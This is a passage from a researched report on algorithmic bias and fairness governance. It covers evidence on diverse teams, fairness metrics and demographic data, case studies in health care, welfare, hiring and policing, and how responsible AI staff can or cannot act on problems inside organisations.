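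These accounts make it plausible that diverse teams notice problems earlier. The example of the deaf colleague is the most convincing, because that colleague probably knew things about communicating that hearing engineers would have had to research. The vitiligo example is less clear, since a uniform team with a thorough test plan might have made the same change.

Participants in the case study in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) also said that teams whose members had similar backgrounds often struggled to recognise biases, particularly against groups with no member on the team.

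Neither set of accounts shows that the finished systems treated people more fairly. De Souza Santos and colleagues did not measure the systems' results or compare the four projects with similar ones run by less diverse teams. Their participants did not emphasise any drawbacks of diversity, although earlier studies have found communication problems and conflict in diverse software teams. The researchers acknowledge that participants were not anonymous to them and may have given socially desirable answers, and suggest that questions about reducing bias may have led people to think of diversity's benefits.

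In a survey of AI professionals in Silicon Valley, Park's *Algorithmic Bias, Marketplaces, and Diversity Regulation* (2024) found that diversity of values was associated with less AI bias. Demographic diversity alone made no significant difference to bias or to efforts to reduce it.

This agrees with Cowgill and colleagues' finding that an engineer's sex or ethnicity does not predict how biased the code is. But Park's data are self-reported and come from a single point in time. Someone who likes her employer may report both open debate and unbiased products, even if the two are unrelated. Park describes the results as preliminary, and did so again when presenting them at a conference in August 2025 (Park, 2025).

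Employers could easily misuse the finding about values. Edelman's research showed that management writers had already stretched the idea of diversity to include differences in thought and lifestyle. A company could cite Park's survey to defend an all-male team whose members disagree about politics, although the survey does not show that such a team would build a fairer system.

### When personal experience helps

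The evidence that personal experience helps is stronger when the task is to recognise a demeaning answer from a chatbot. AI companies look for such answers by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system behave badly. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google DeepMind and Google, collected 8,360 red-teaming conversations from 225 testers. The researchers instructed some testers to provoke hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, such as women of a given ethnicity. Members of the targeted group then judged most of those conversations, and outsiders judged some for comparison.

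Members of the targeted group made more sensitive judgements. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) also cites research in which members of a group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. A more sensitive judgement is not necessarily more accurate, because harm can't be scored objectively the way maths can. But members of a group are more likely to know the stereotypes about them, and they are the people a demeaning answer would hurt.

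Kim and colleagues recruited 20 South Koreans who had studied at universities outside the Seoul area and had faced prejudice because of it. The participants used those experiences to find ways to provoke biased answers from language models. The work caused them stress and negative thoughts about their own group, but also gave them a sense of agency. All 20 belonged to the stereotyped group, so the study cannot show how many of the biased answers outsiders would have missed.

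A Californian company could meet every hiring target for sex and ethnicity and still employ nobody who knew about this Korean prejudice. It could fill such a gap by recruiting outside testers, as these researchers did, which is quicker than changing who develops the system. But outside testers usually arrive once there is something to test, and they may have no say in what the company builds.

According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), many social media companies at first relied only on their own engineers and other staff to identify harmful content, and as a result often underestimated the harm to women, ethnic minorities and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities.

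### How both findings can be true

Diverse teams may notice more problems even if women and minority engineers do not write fairer code on their own, because the two findings concern different kinds of work. The engineers in Cowgill and colleagues' study had to correct a statistical flaw in a dataset, which takes technical skill, and being a woman does not help an engineer know which people are missing from the data. A deaf engineer working on sign language, however, has relevant knowledge that most hearing colleagues lack.

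The engineers in the experiment also had little influence over the task, because the researchers had already decided what to predict, which data to use and how to measure success. On a real project, somebody might ask whether an employer should predict maths scores from biographical details at all, or object that the data leave out too many people. Advocates of diverse teams expect them to be better at raising such questions, but the engineers had no opportunity to raise them in the experiment.

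The engineers also had an unusual incentive to correct the skew, because they earned grades or prizes for accuracy on a representative population. A company may instead judge a model on data with the same skew, and an engineer who corrects the problem can then appear to have made the model worse. A more diverse team would help little in that case unless someone persuaded the company to change how it judged the model.

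Better data reduced bias more reliably than anything else in the experiment, so a diverse team might help most by insisting on better data before anyone writes code. None of these studies tested whether diverse teams do this. To find out, researchers could randomly assign working engineers to mixed or uniform teams and give each team a loosely worded brief and a data budget. They could compare what data the teams collected and how the finished systems treated different groups.

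Until someone runs such an experiment, a company has little reason to treat hiring as a substitute for better data. The existing experiment suggests that if a company recruits more women but trains its next model on the same skewed records, that model will be about as biased as the last one.

### Being present and being heard

The averaging example gave both engineers an equal say. Suppose instead that the company gives the man's predictions a weight of 90% and the woman's 10%. With a correlation of 0.4, the combined variance, as a share of one engineer's, is:

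**0.9² + 0.1² + 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.4 ≈ 0.89**

With equal weights, the figure was 0.7. The mixed pair has therefore lost almost all of its advantage over the two similar engineers, whose figure was 0.9. The company's diversity statistics would be the same either way.

Real teams do not usually set such weights openly, but they may listen to some members more than others. Magalhães and colleagues cite research suggesting that diverse software teams work better when members have "psychological safety", the sense that they can speak up without being punished or humiliated. In less welcoming teams, developers from under-represented groups are more likely to feel anxious, struggle to communicate or leave.

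A policy can try to give these developers more say, for example by requiring a team to record any member's concern about a risky feature and answer it in writing. Under a simple majority vote, by contrast, one engineer who recognises a problem can lose to four who do not. The student experiment does not show which rule works better, because each pair had to agree on its ratings.

People who speak up can also be worse off for it. *Organization Matters* (2025) cites research showing that responsible AI work often falls to volunteers from marginalised groups and rarely advances their careers. An engineer who spends her evenings testing a speech recogniser on her own accent has less time for the work that earns promotions. If she leaves as a result, the team loses the knowledge that made her a useful tester. Her employer could instead make the testing part of her job, with paid time for it, and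 count it towards promotion.

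## What teams measure before and after release

Paid time for testing is useful only if the tester knows what to measure. Suppose a company's diversity policy includes the clause "the system must work equally well for all groups". A team has to turn that clause into a series of decisions, and at each one it can either change the system or add documentation.

| Step | What an integrated rule requires | Document-only version |
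|---|---|---|
| Choose groups and metric | Named groups, including combinations such as older women, and a metric that suits the decision | A commitment to fairness for everyone |
| Obtain demographic data | A lawful source of group labels for testing, and a count of missing ones | A statement that the company holds no sensitive data |
| Test | Results for each group, with sample sizes | One accuracy figure for everyone |
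| Set a threshold | The largest acceptable gap, fixed before the test | A promise to review "significant" gaps |
| Correct | A changed system and a repeat of the test | A list of known limitations |
| Release | A named person who must refuse a system that fails | A sign-off form with no option to refuse |
| Monitor | The same test on live decisions, and a gap size that suspends the system | A yearly review of the policy's wording |

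CSIRO advises teams to analyse fairness throughout development, keep re-evaluating their models and look for unfairness at the overlap of age, gender and ethnicity.

### Choosing a metric and a sample

*Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* defines three common meanings of a system working "equally well" for different groups. Demographic parity requires the system to select the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to select the same share of the qualified people in each group. Equalised odds also requires it to select the same share of the unqualified people in each group.

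Fairness metrics can conflict. For example, a hospital model might pick patients for extra care from two groups of 1,000, where 400 patients in the first group and 100 in the second need it. If the model finds 80% of the patients in need and wrongly picks 10% of the others in each group, it satisfies equalised odds. But it selects 380 people from the first group and 170 from the second, so it fails demographic parity. Of those it selects, 84% in the first group need care, compared with 47% in the second. A team that chooses its metric after seeing the results can usually find one that its model passes.

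The team also has to test the model on enough people from each group. If it gets 6 of 40 people wrong, the measured error rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 29%. Practitioners interviewed for *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* named improvised testing and inadequate metrics among the warning signs of later unfairness.

### Why deleting group labels can hide a gap

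Suppose a bank checks its loan model against 10,000 past applicants whose outcomes it knows.

| | People tested | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger ethnic group | 9,000 | 270 | 3% |
| Smaller ethnic group | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 420 | 4.2% |

The model is right 95.8% of the time overall, but it is wrong five times as often about the smaller group. If the bank deletes ethnicity from its records to protect privacy, only the bottom row of the table is left. Even if the bank knows from a census that a tenth of its applicants belong to the smaller group, the error rate for that group could be anywhere from 0% to 42%, given 420 errors in total.

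A facial recognition algorithm used by British police had a much larger gap in error rates between groups. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the algorithm, which forces used to search for faces in the Police National Database. At the police's operational setting, it found the right person in more than 99% of searches when that person was in the database, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that, at a lower setting, the false match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women. To calculate these rates, the laboratory had to know which group the person in each test photograph belonged to.

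A company can hide ethnicity from a model and still keep it for testing. Hiding the label stops the model from using it directly, but if the company also deletes it from the test records, no one can check whether the model still treats ethnic groups differently.

### How other variables carry group information

Leaving out information about a person's group is often not enough to prevent discrimination, because other facts about the person are related to that group. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO used a simple scoring rule to decide which students to investigate for wrongly claiming the grant for living away from home. The rule gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents. It did not use students' origins, yet it contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background. In 2024,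 the Dutch government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) re-examined the rule with a clustering method that looks for differently treated groups without using demographic labels. The method divided 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters. The researchers then used official statistics to estimate each cluster's make-up.

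| Cluster | Students | Classed as high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

If background made no difference to a student's chances within each cluster, these figures imply that the rule classed about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, and 18% of the others. This is a rough estimate, since the chances probably did vary within clusters.

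Clustering helps when an auditor has no labels, but it cannot replace them. The method grouped students by the same three variables that the rule used, so it was likely to separate high scores from low ones. Only the official statistics showed that the third cluster contained so many students with a migration background. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for human experts, who still have to judge whether a difference amounts to discrimination.

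### The case for privacy, and some compromises

There are good reasons not to collect demographic data. A leaked list of people's religions or sexual orientations could put them in danger. The data can also make discrimination easier. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that the agency's search software let staff filter candidates by sex and age. An auditor could use those fields to detect discrimination against older women, but a recruiter could also use them to exclude older women.

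European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The EU's AI Act introduces a possible exception where such data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but Holstege and colleagues report that it is unclear how the two laws fit together. Teams can therefore choose anonymisation in good faith. Practitioners surveyed by Malik and colleagues reported anonymising data more often than auditing datasets.

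The Dutch case offers a workable compromise. The national statistics office kept the data on students' origins and released only totals for each combination of education, age and distance, so the auditors never saw an individual student's origin. It rounded the totals to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than 10 people. This protects privacy well but makes the analysis less precise, and the smallest minorities can disappear from the results.

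A private company cannot usually get help from a national statistics office. It could ask some of its users to volunteer their details for a test, have a separate team or outside body hold the answers, and delete them afterwards. But the volunteers might differ from the people who decline. The Barcelona agency had the same problem with ordinary records, because gender was missing from 24% of them.

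### A health-care algorithm with the wrong target

The best-known evidence that changes at this level affect results comes from an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients scoring in the top 3% were automatically considered for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments.

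The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. A team that tested only whether the predictions were accurate for each group would have passed the algorithm.

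The hospital wanted to find patients who needed care, but cost was a poor substitute for need. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because they had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to receive the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. In a simulation that removed this gap, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

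Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the target.

| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
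| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The model that predicted illness was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones, so which model is more accurate depends on which patients the hospital wants to find.

The developer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the developer replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

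This is strong evidence that a technical change can make a model much fairer, because the same model-building process gave a very different result on the same data. However, the 84% describes the model's scores and does not show that more Black patients received care or became healthier. When the study appeared, the developer still planned to include the improvements in a later version. The correction began with outside researchers rather than a diversity policy, and they needed the hospital's records of race to find the problem.

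Human review had done little to raise the share of Black patients in the programme. Doctors could consider information beyond the score when enrolling patients, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, while choosing the sickest of them would have produced 26.9%.

A policy could require a team to justify its prediction target before it builds anything. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question on whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. This check may not need much data. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, researchers used 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, to compare three targets and identify the least biased. They did need to know each patient's race.

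### An employment agency with equal totals

Software was only one part of the process at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, so choosing the right target would not have been enough. When an employer sends the agency a vacancy, a staff member turns it into search terms, runs them through the commercial platform TalentClue, reviews the profiles it returns and sends the employer a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

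Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. Shortlisting looked less equal when the audit divided the vacancies by type.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
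| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women aged 46 to 55 also had a ratio of 0.77 compared with men of the same age, although the published rates, 10.4% and 13.3%, give 0.78. A policy that required only a total for each sex would not have revealed any of this.

The contrast between the equal totals and the gaps is slightly weaker than it looks, because the totals describe hiring and the gaps describe shortlisting, an earlier stage. The hiring totals also rest on the weakest data, since the agency did not systematically collect outcomes after it sent out a shortlist. The salary data are incomplete too. The audit gives men an overall shortlisting rate of 11.89%, higher than their rate in any salary band, which is possible only if many entries had no recorded salary.

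The audit could not compare equally qualified men and women because it had no data on skills or experience. It also could not show whether the gaps came from the candidates, the platform or the staff. TalentClue's supplier did not disclose how it matched and ranked people, and the agency kept no record of search terms or of the candidates the platform left out. The data included no candidates over 55, although that age group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the dataset. An integrated rule would have required the records needed to answer these questions.

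Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous evaluation with support from independent providers, but works for Eticas, which carries out audits like this one. The recommendation should therefore be treated with some care, though the figures independently support it.

### Hiring tools from several suppliers

Private employers often combine even more components. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) reviewed research and regulations on hiring systems where one supplier's software reads CVs, another's ranks the candidates and the employer sets the cut-off. They argue that each part can pass its own test while the whole system discriminates.

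This invented example uses multiplication. Each tool scores above the four-fifths threshold when its supplier tests it on the candidates it receives.

| Stage | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV reader passes on | 80% | 68% | 0.85 |
| Ranking tool shortlists, of those passed on | 50% | 42.5% | 0.85 |
| Both stages together | 40% | 28.9% | 0.72 |

Suppliers may also define fairness differently, so two of them can truthfully report that they have dealt with bias after taking different steps. One might only hide candidates' sex from its tool, while another adjusts its rankings so that men and women advance at equal rates.

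An employer may be legally responsible for a gap that the combined system produces but unable to change the supplier's model. The supplier can change the model but may not know how the employer has configured it. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend contracts that state who must repair what, by when and at whose expense. They also suggest that employers record the software version and cut-off used for each decision, set a threshold for suspending the system, and prepare to screen candidates by hand while it is suspended.

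An employer that knows its applicants' sex can calculate the ratio in the bottom row from its own shortlist, without looking inside either tool. Finding the cause is harder, but counts of men and women after each stage would reveal much of it. Sharma and Molamohammadi therefore go too far in claiming that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. Their study is a review and includes no measurements of any system, so it shows how such failures can happen but not how often.

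### Why a passing test can expire

A system that passes before release can fail later because the applicants, the software or the people using it have changed. At the Barcelona agency, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate halved from about 18% to 9%. Assuming roughly equal numbers of men and women, the impact ratio rose from around 0.69 to 0.87, so the agency would have failed the four-fifths test in 2017 and passed it in 2022. Galdón-Clavell found no record of a deliberate change that would explain the improvement, and a gap could also widen without one.

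Amsterdam's testing before release did not remove bias from Smart Check, an algorithm that selected welfare applications for investigation. Early tests showed ethnic bias, so the city adjusted the model. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. The city's entry on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website, describes a bias analysis that covered characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. But in a pilot with real applications, the system was still biased and no more effective than caseworkers, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. A summary by the Rainforest Journalism Fund lists bias against women among the remaining problems. The city then abandoned the system.

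Amsterdam's testing contributed to the decision, as did poor performance and political pressure. Other public bodies had no test results to act on. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that Rotterdam told journalists it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and that France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

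Even an effective correction may not last. After learning that their face search was biased, British police leaders ordered forces to use a stricter matching threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the leaders reversed the order the following month, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had previously told it about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

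The police may not have had to choose between generating leads and treating groups fairly. Biometric Update reports that NPL found no significant demographic variation in the performance of the algorithm that the Home Office intends to use in a new national service. At its best settings, the algorithm found every true match and made no false ones in any group. The laboratory's tests cannot guarantee the same results in police work, so somebody will have to keep measuring its performance once the police are using it.

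Monitoring can also lead to action. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the force paused its use of live facial recognition cameras after a study found racial bias. CSIRO's *Implement inclusive and transparent feedback mechanisms for stakeholders* advises organisations to let users report harms and to use the reports when updating a system. Such reports cannot replace measurement, though, because rejected applicants rarely know how others fared.

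### What reported incidents can show

Public databases of AI failures collect the problems that do become known. Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2024), in *AI for All*, reviewed incidents in two of them to find out how many involved diversity or inclusion. They classified each report with four questions:

1. Did the incident affect people? If not, it was unrelated.
2. Did the report explicitly mention a diversity attribute, such as race, age, language or location? If so, it was related.
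3. If not, did it involve bias, unfairness or discrimination? If so, they needed more information.
4. If not, did it imply a diversity attribute, for example through a victim's name? If so, they again needed more information. Otherwise it was unrelated.

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC repository |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reviewed | 551 | 310 |
| Related to diversity or inclusion | 189 (34%) | 144 (46%) |
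| More information needed | 80 (15%) | 50 (16%) |
| Unrelated | 282 (51%) | 116 (37%) |

The paper's abstract gives the share as "almost half", which is true only of the second database. The share across both databases is 39%, though some incidents may appear in both. Race was the most common attribute in each database.

The classification left room for judgement. When a second researcher independently coded the first 100 incidents, the two researchers disagreed on 26 and settled the differences by discussion. The second question is also very broad. If a delivery robot knocked over a 70-year-old man because its brakes failed, a report that gave his age could count as related to diversity.

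These shares do not show how many incidents a diversity policy would have prevented, because the researchers did not establish what caused each incident. They described their method as preliminary, pending a causal analysis. Bano and Zowghi nevertheless wrote in 2026 that the harms traced back to unrepresentative data and neglected diversity principles. Causes are often hard to establish from news reports, and Paeth, Atherton and colleagues conclude in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025) that some uncertainty is unavoidable.

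The review also did not record whether the organisations involved had a policy, or whether they followed it. Without that information and a count of similar systems that caused no incident, nobody can say whether organisations with policies have fewer failures. The databases are more useful as a source of test cases. A team building a hiring tool can look up how earlier tools failed and check its own for the same faults.

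### One model, many untested uses

The steps in the policy clause depend on a team knowing what its system will decide, which the developer of a general-purpose language model does not know. A recruiter can paste 50 CVs into a chatbot and ask for the best five, and a teacher can use the same model to mark essays. The developer can test some common uses, but a model that answers medical questions equally well for men and women may still rank their CVs differently.

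In a 2025 study, Bano and Zowghi ran a simulated recruitment exercise with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, using 300 candidate profiles for four software jobs. Both systems favoured male profiles, especially for senior roles. The exercise involved no real applicants. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4, so an employer that had relied on a fairness test of that model would have to repeat the test on its replacement.

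Much of the testing therefore falls to the organisation that uses the model for a particular purpose. An employer would first need to know that its recruiters were using a chatbot. It could then run a counterfactual test, using the recruiters' exact instructions and pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's. It would need to run each pair several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, and repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model or a recruiter rewrites the instructions.

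## Who inside the organisation can act on a fairness problem

Repeating a test does no good if nobody acts on a bad result. Suppose a data scientist at a bank finds, three weeks before launch, that a new loan model rejects qualified older applicants twice as often as qualified younger ones. Fixing the model would take two months and require expensive new data. She has to find a manager who can postpone the launch and another who will pay for the data, and both may stand to earn a bonus for launching on time.

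Most of what researchers know about such moments comes from interviews with responsible AI staff, the employees whose job is to find and reduce harms from their organisation's AI systems. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* draws on 25 interviews and about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people at eight technology companies between February and July 2023. AI companies have changed a good deal since then, so these studies are best read as accounts of how organisations worked at the time.

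People who agree to such interviews are not typical employees. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* reports contacting more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Rakova and colleagues found participants through earlier participants. Those who took part may have been more committed than their colleagues, or more frustrated. A product manager who quietly fixed a gap would probably not appear in any of the three samples. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how a test result can get lost, but not of how often this happens.

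### Who hears about the problem

In 2019 it was often unclear whom to tell about a fairness problem. Of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 volunteered for responsible AI work on top of another job, and 14 worked on it alone. One recalled that raising unfairness at work led to the question "Whose job is this?" Another took screenshots of an algorithm's problematic results and shared them with key colleagues to win support.

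Personal contacts of this kind are easily lost because technology companies often reorganise their teams. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, one intern reported that his team had had three bosses in three months. A director said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because a small team could not audit every product and each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He also said he had never noticed a fairness problem around a launch, although academics had criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Other managers may not know that such a team exists, which prevents it from influencing their decisions. The researchers wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replies are too few to generalise from.

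Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, assessed a multinational with more than 50 business units, which make many of their own decisions about AI. (Five of the nine authors work at LVMH, the luxury goods group.) The multinational's responsible AI charter formally applied to every unit, but each interpreted it in its own way, and the company was still developing central compliance checks in 2024. Some units used fairness metrics when evaluating models, while others looked only at performance.

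High-risk projects often had no single, fixed route for passing a problem to someone more senior. A unit could deal with an incident itself and never tell the others. This is a serious weakness because the group had helped develop more than half of the AI systems its units used, so the same fault could have affected several units. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues had no access to code or system data, so they could not check whether units with clearer routes had fairer systems.

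Smaller studies suggest that the confusion is common. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, recruited through their own networks. Ten saw a need for clearer lines of responsibility, and three mentioned new AI councils or steering committees. The British trade association techUK also finds that organisations disagree about where responsible AI staff should sit and what authority they should have.

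### Who can delay a release

Product managers usually decide when to launch. Ahlawat and colleagues found that responsible AI staff had much more control over measuring problems than over correcting them, since measuring does not interfere with a launch. One applied scientist recalled the instructions for a major product three months from release: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined guidelines and release procedures, so an inspector who checked only for procedures would have found nothing wrong.

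The same scientist thought it was right for product managers to make the final decision, because a model also has to be useful and affordable. This view has some merit, since a team that the company judges only on preventing harm might block a medical tool that helps every group but helps some more than others. But the arrangement provides accountability only if the product manager has to explain the gap between groups and bears consequences for it.

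Lawyers had more power than responsible AI staff. One manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a single lawyer says regulation requires a change, that overrides any disagreement among executives.

Product teams often asked for a review only after training a model, when the launch date left little room for changes. Interviewees in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* had better experiences when they reviewed a product at the design stage and could still influence its direction. The same paper cites a 2022 survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. That figure does not measure how many recommendations organisations ignore, because it counts an auditor with one unimplemented recommendation the same as an auditor with fifty.

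Competition may weaken internal reviewers further. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. All four had visible structures for ethical oversight, but Frimpong concluded that these were often advisory and lost influence as pressure to launch increased.

The evidence for this is thin. Frimpong worked alone, used only public documents, and chose companies that already had documented controversies or disputes, so the study was likely to find conflict. It included no companies under less competitive pressure for comparison, so it cannot show that competition caused the conflict. Conflict was less visible at Microsoft, which had formal review processes before the recent AI boom. Frimpong interprets the Microsoft case as a sign that mature governance does not remove the risk, but it could also mean that mature governance helps.

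### Who pays for the correction

Responsible AI teams may have no money to correct the problems they find. A correction can require a new dataset, people to relabel an old one, or several weeks of engineers' time. According to *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, staff sometimes had to persuade the product team to pay for this out of its own project budget. Most of the benefit, however, goes to people outside the company.

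It is hard to argue for fairness work without a target. When responsible AI staff recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often there was no clear answer, although revenue and user numbers did have targets. At a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged, an intern's team had to find evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. The intern never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

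Companies also judged corrections by how many users they would reach, which is a particular problem for diversity policies. If a speech recogniser fails 30% of users with a certain accent, who make up 2% of all users, a perfect correction would help only 0.6% of all users. Ahlawat and colleagues found that projects for small groups were hard to justify for this reason, and that staff worried how such projects would look in their own evaluations.

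In other cases, making a model fairer would reduce profit. A senior data analyst told McCormack and colleagues that senior leaders receive several options for a model and choose mainly by their financial targets. These leaders have the information and authority to act on a fairness problem, but they can still choose the less fair model. Six of the 15 interviewees mentioned a conflict between fairness and profitability. Six interviewees said their organisations lacked systematic bias testing, and where testing did happen, it usually depended on somebody's personal interest.

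### Who gains and who takes the risk

Employees often gained little by finding a problem. One person told Rakova and colleagues that many volunteers had trouble fitting responsible AI work into their performance reviews. Some of McCormack and colleagues' interviewees described a company bonus that depended on obtaining compliance certificates, which instead rewarded staff for judging that a system had passed, even if they had done the bare minimum. The certificate they discussed most was for information security, but a bonus for a fairness certificate could have the same effect.

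The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes research on engineers who recognised ethical problems but lacked the power to act on them. The researchers blame tick-box compliance, commercial deadlines and rewards for speed, and call the result "compliance theatre". If they are right, teaching engineers more about ethics will not help much. That would fit the earlier experiment in which a written code of ethics did not significantly change developers' choices.

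Raising a concern could also be risky. One interviewee in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* had started his employer's AI ethics work but left because he expected that he would have to become a whistleblower, with no protection, if a problem surfaced around a launch. Many participants said the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups. A woman of colour said that colleagues who had experienced discrimination were often the most committed to the work. She felt she had to speak up when she saw something terrible and stay diplomatic when people responded with hostility. Many participants also mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist and AI ethics researcher whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines.

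These accounts make it plausible that marginalised staff face greater risks, but the researchers did not compare what happened to different employees who raised the same concern. Fear can stop people from reporting a problem even when the risk is smaller than they think. Some of McCormack and colleagues' interviewees had noticed bias but felt unable to act, because they expected resistance or because leaders had dismissed such concerns before.

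### What staff settle for

Responsible AI staff had little formal authority, so they learned to present fairness as something the company already cared about. Ahlawat and colleagues describe staff presenting an issue as a legal risk, a matter of product quality, or a response to a public crisis. A participant in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product.

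Staff can act on a fairness problem when doing so also serves the company's interests. For example, a speech recogniser that understands more accents may attract more customers. But a manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that if an issue carried no near-term legal risk and fixing it would clearly harm the product's results, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road". They call the fairness work that still gets done "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the most basic version of a product a company will release.

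Staff also accepted compromises on individual products. One responsible AI team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product. The product team thought the feature was too exciting to limit, so it kept it and accepted stricter settings elsewhere. Other teams agreed to spread corrections over several releases. That can be sensible when the fault is minor and the product is useful, but only if the later corrections are made. An outsider could check this by comparing the promised dates with the release notes.

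Quick repairs were another common compromise. Before publicly demonstrating new products, one company introduced a list of blocked terms for all its systems, which broke some of them. Blocking can also harm the people it is meant to protect. If a chatbot refuses every question containing the word "gay", the company reduces its risk of being embarrassed by an insult to gay people, but the chatbot will also refuse to help a teenager who says they are being bullied for being gay.

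Even these compromises depended on the team surviving. Companies laid off several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues spoke to, some before the study and some after their interviews. After one company laid off a senior responsible AI employee, a volunteer there informally continued some of the work.

### Reviews that changed or stopped a product

The same interviews describe some successes. At companies with established procedures, responsible AI staff could require essential changes before a release and leave less urgent ones for later. Participants said senior leaders read the documents closely enough to ask about evaluation criteria and whether data had been cherry-picked. One of these procedures began as a voluntary service that staff had to advertise to product teams, and became compulsory once leaders supported it.

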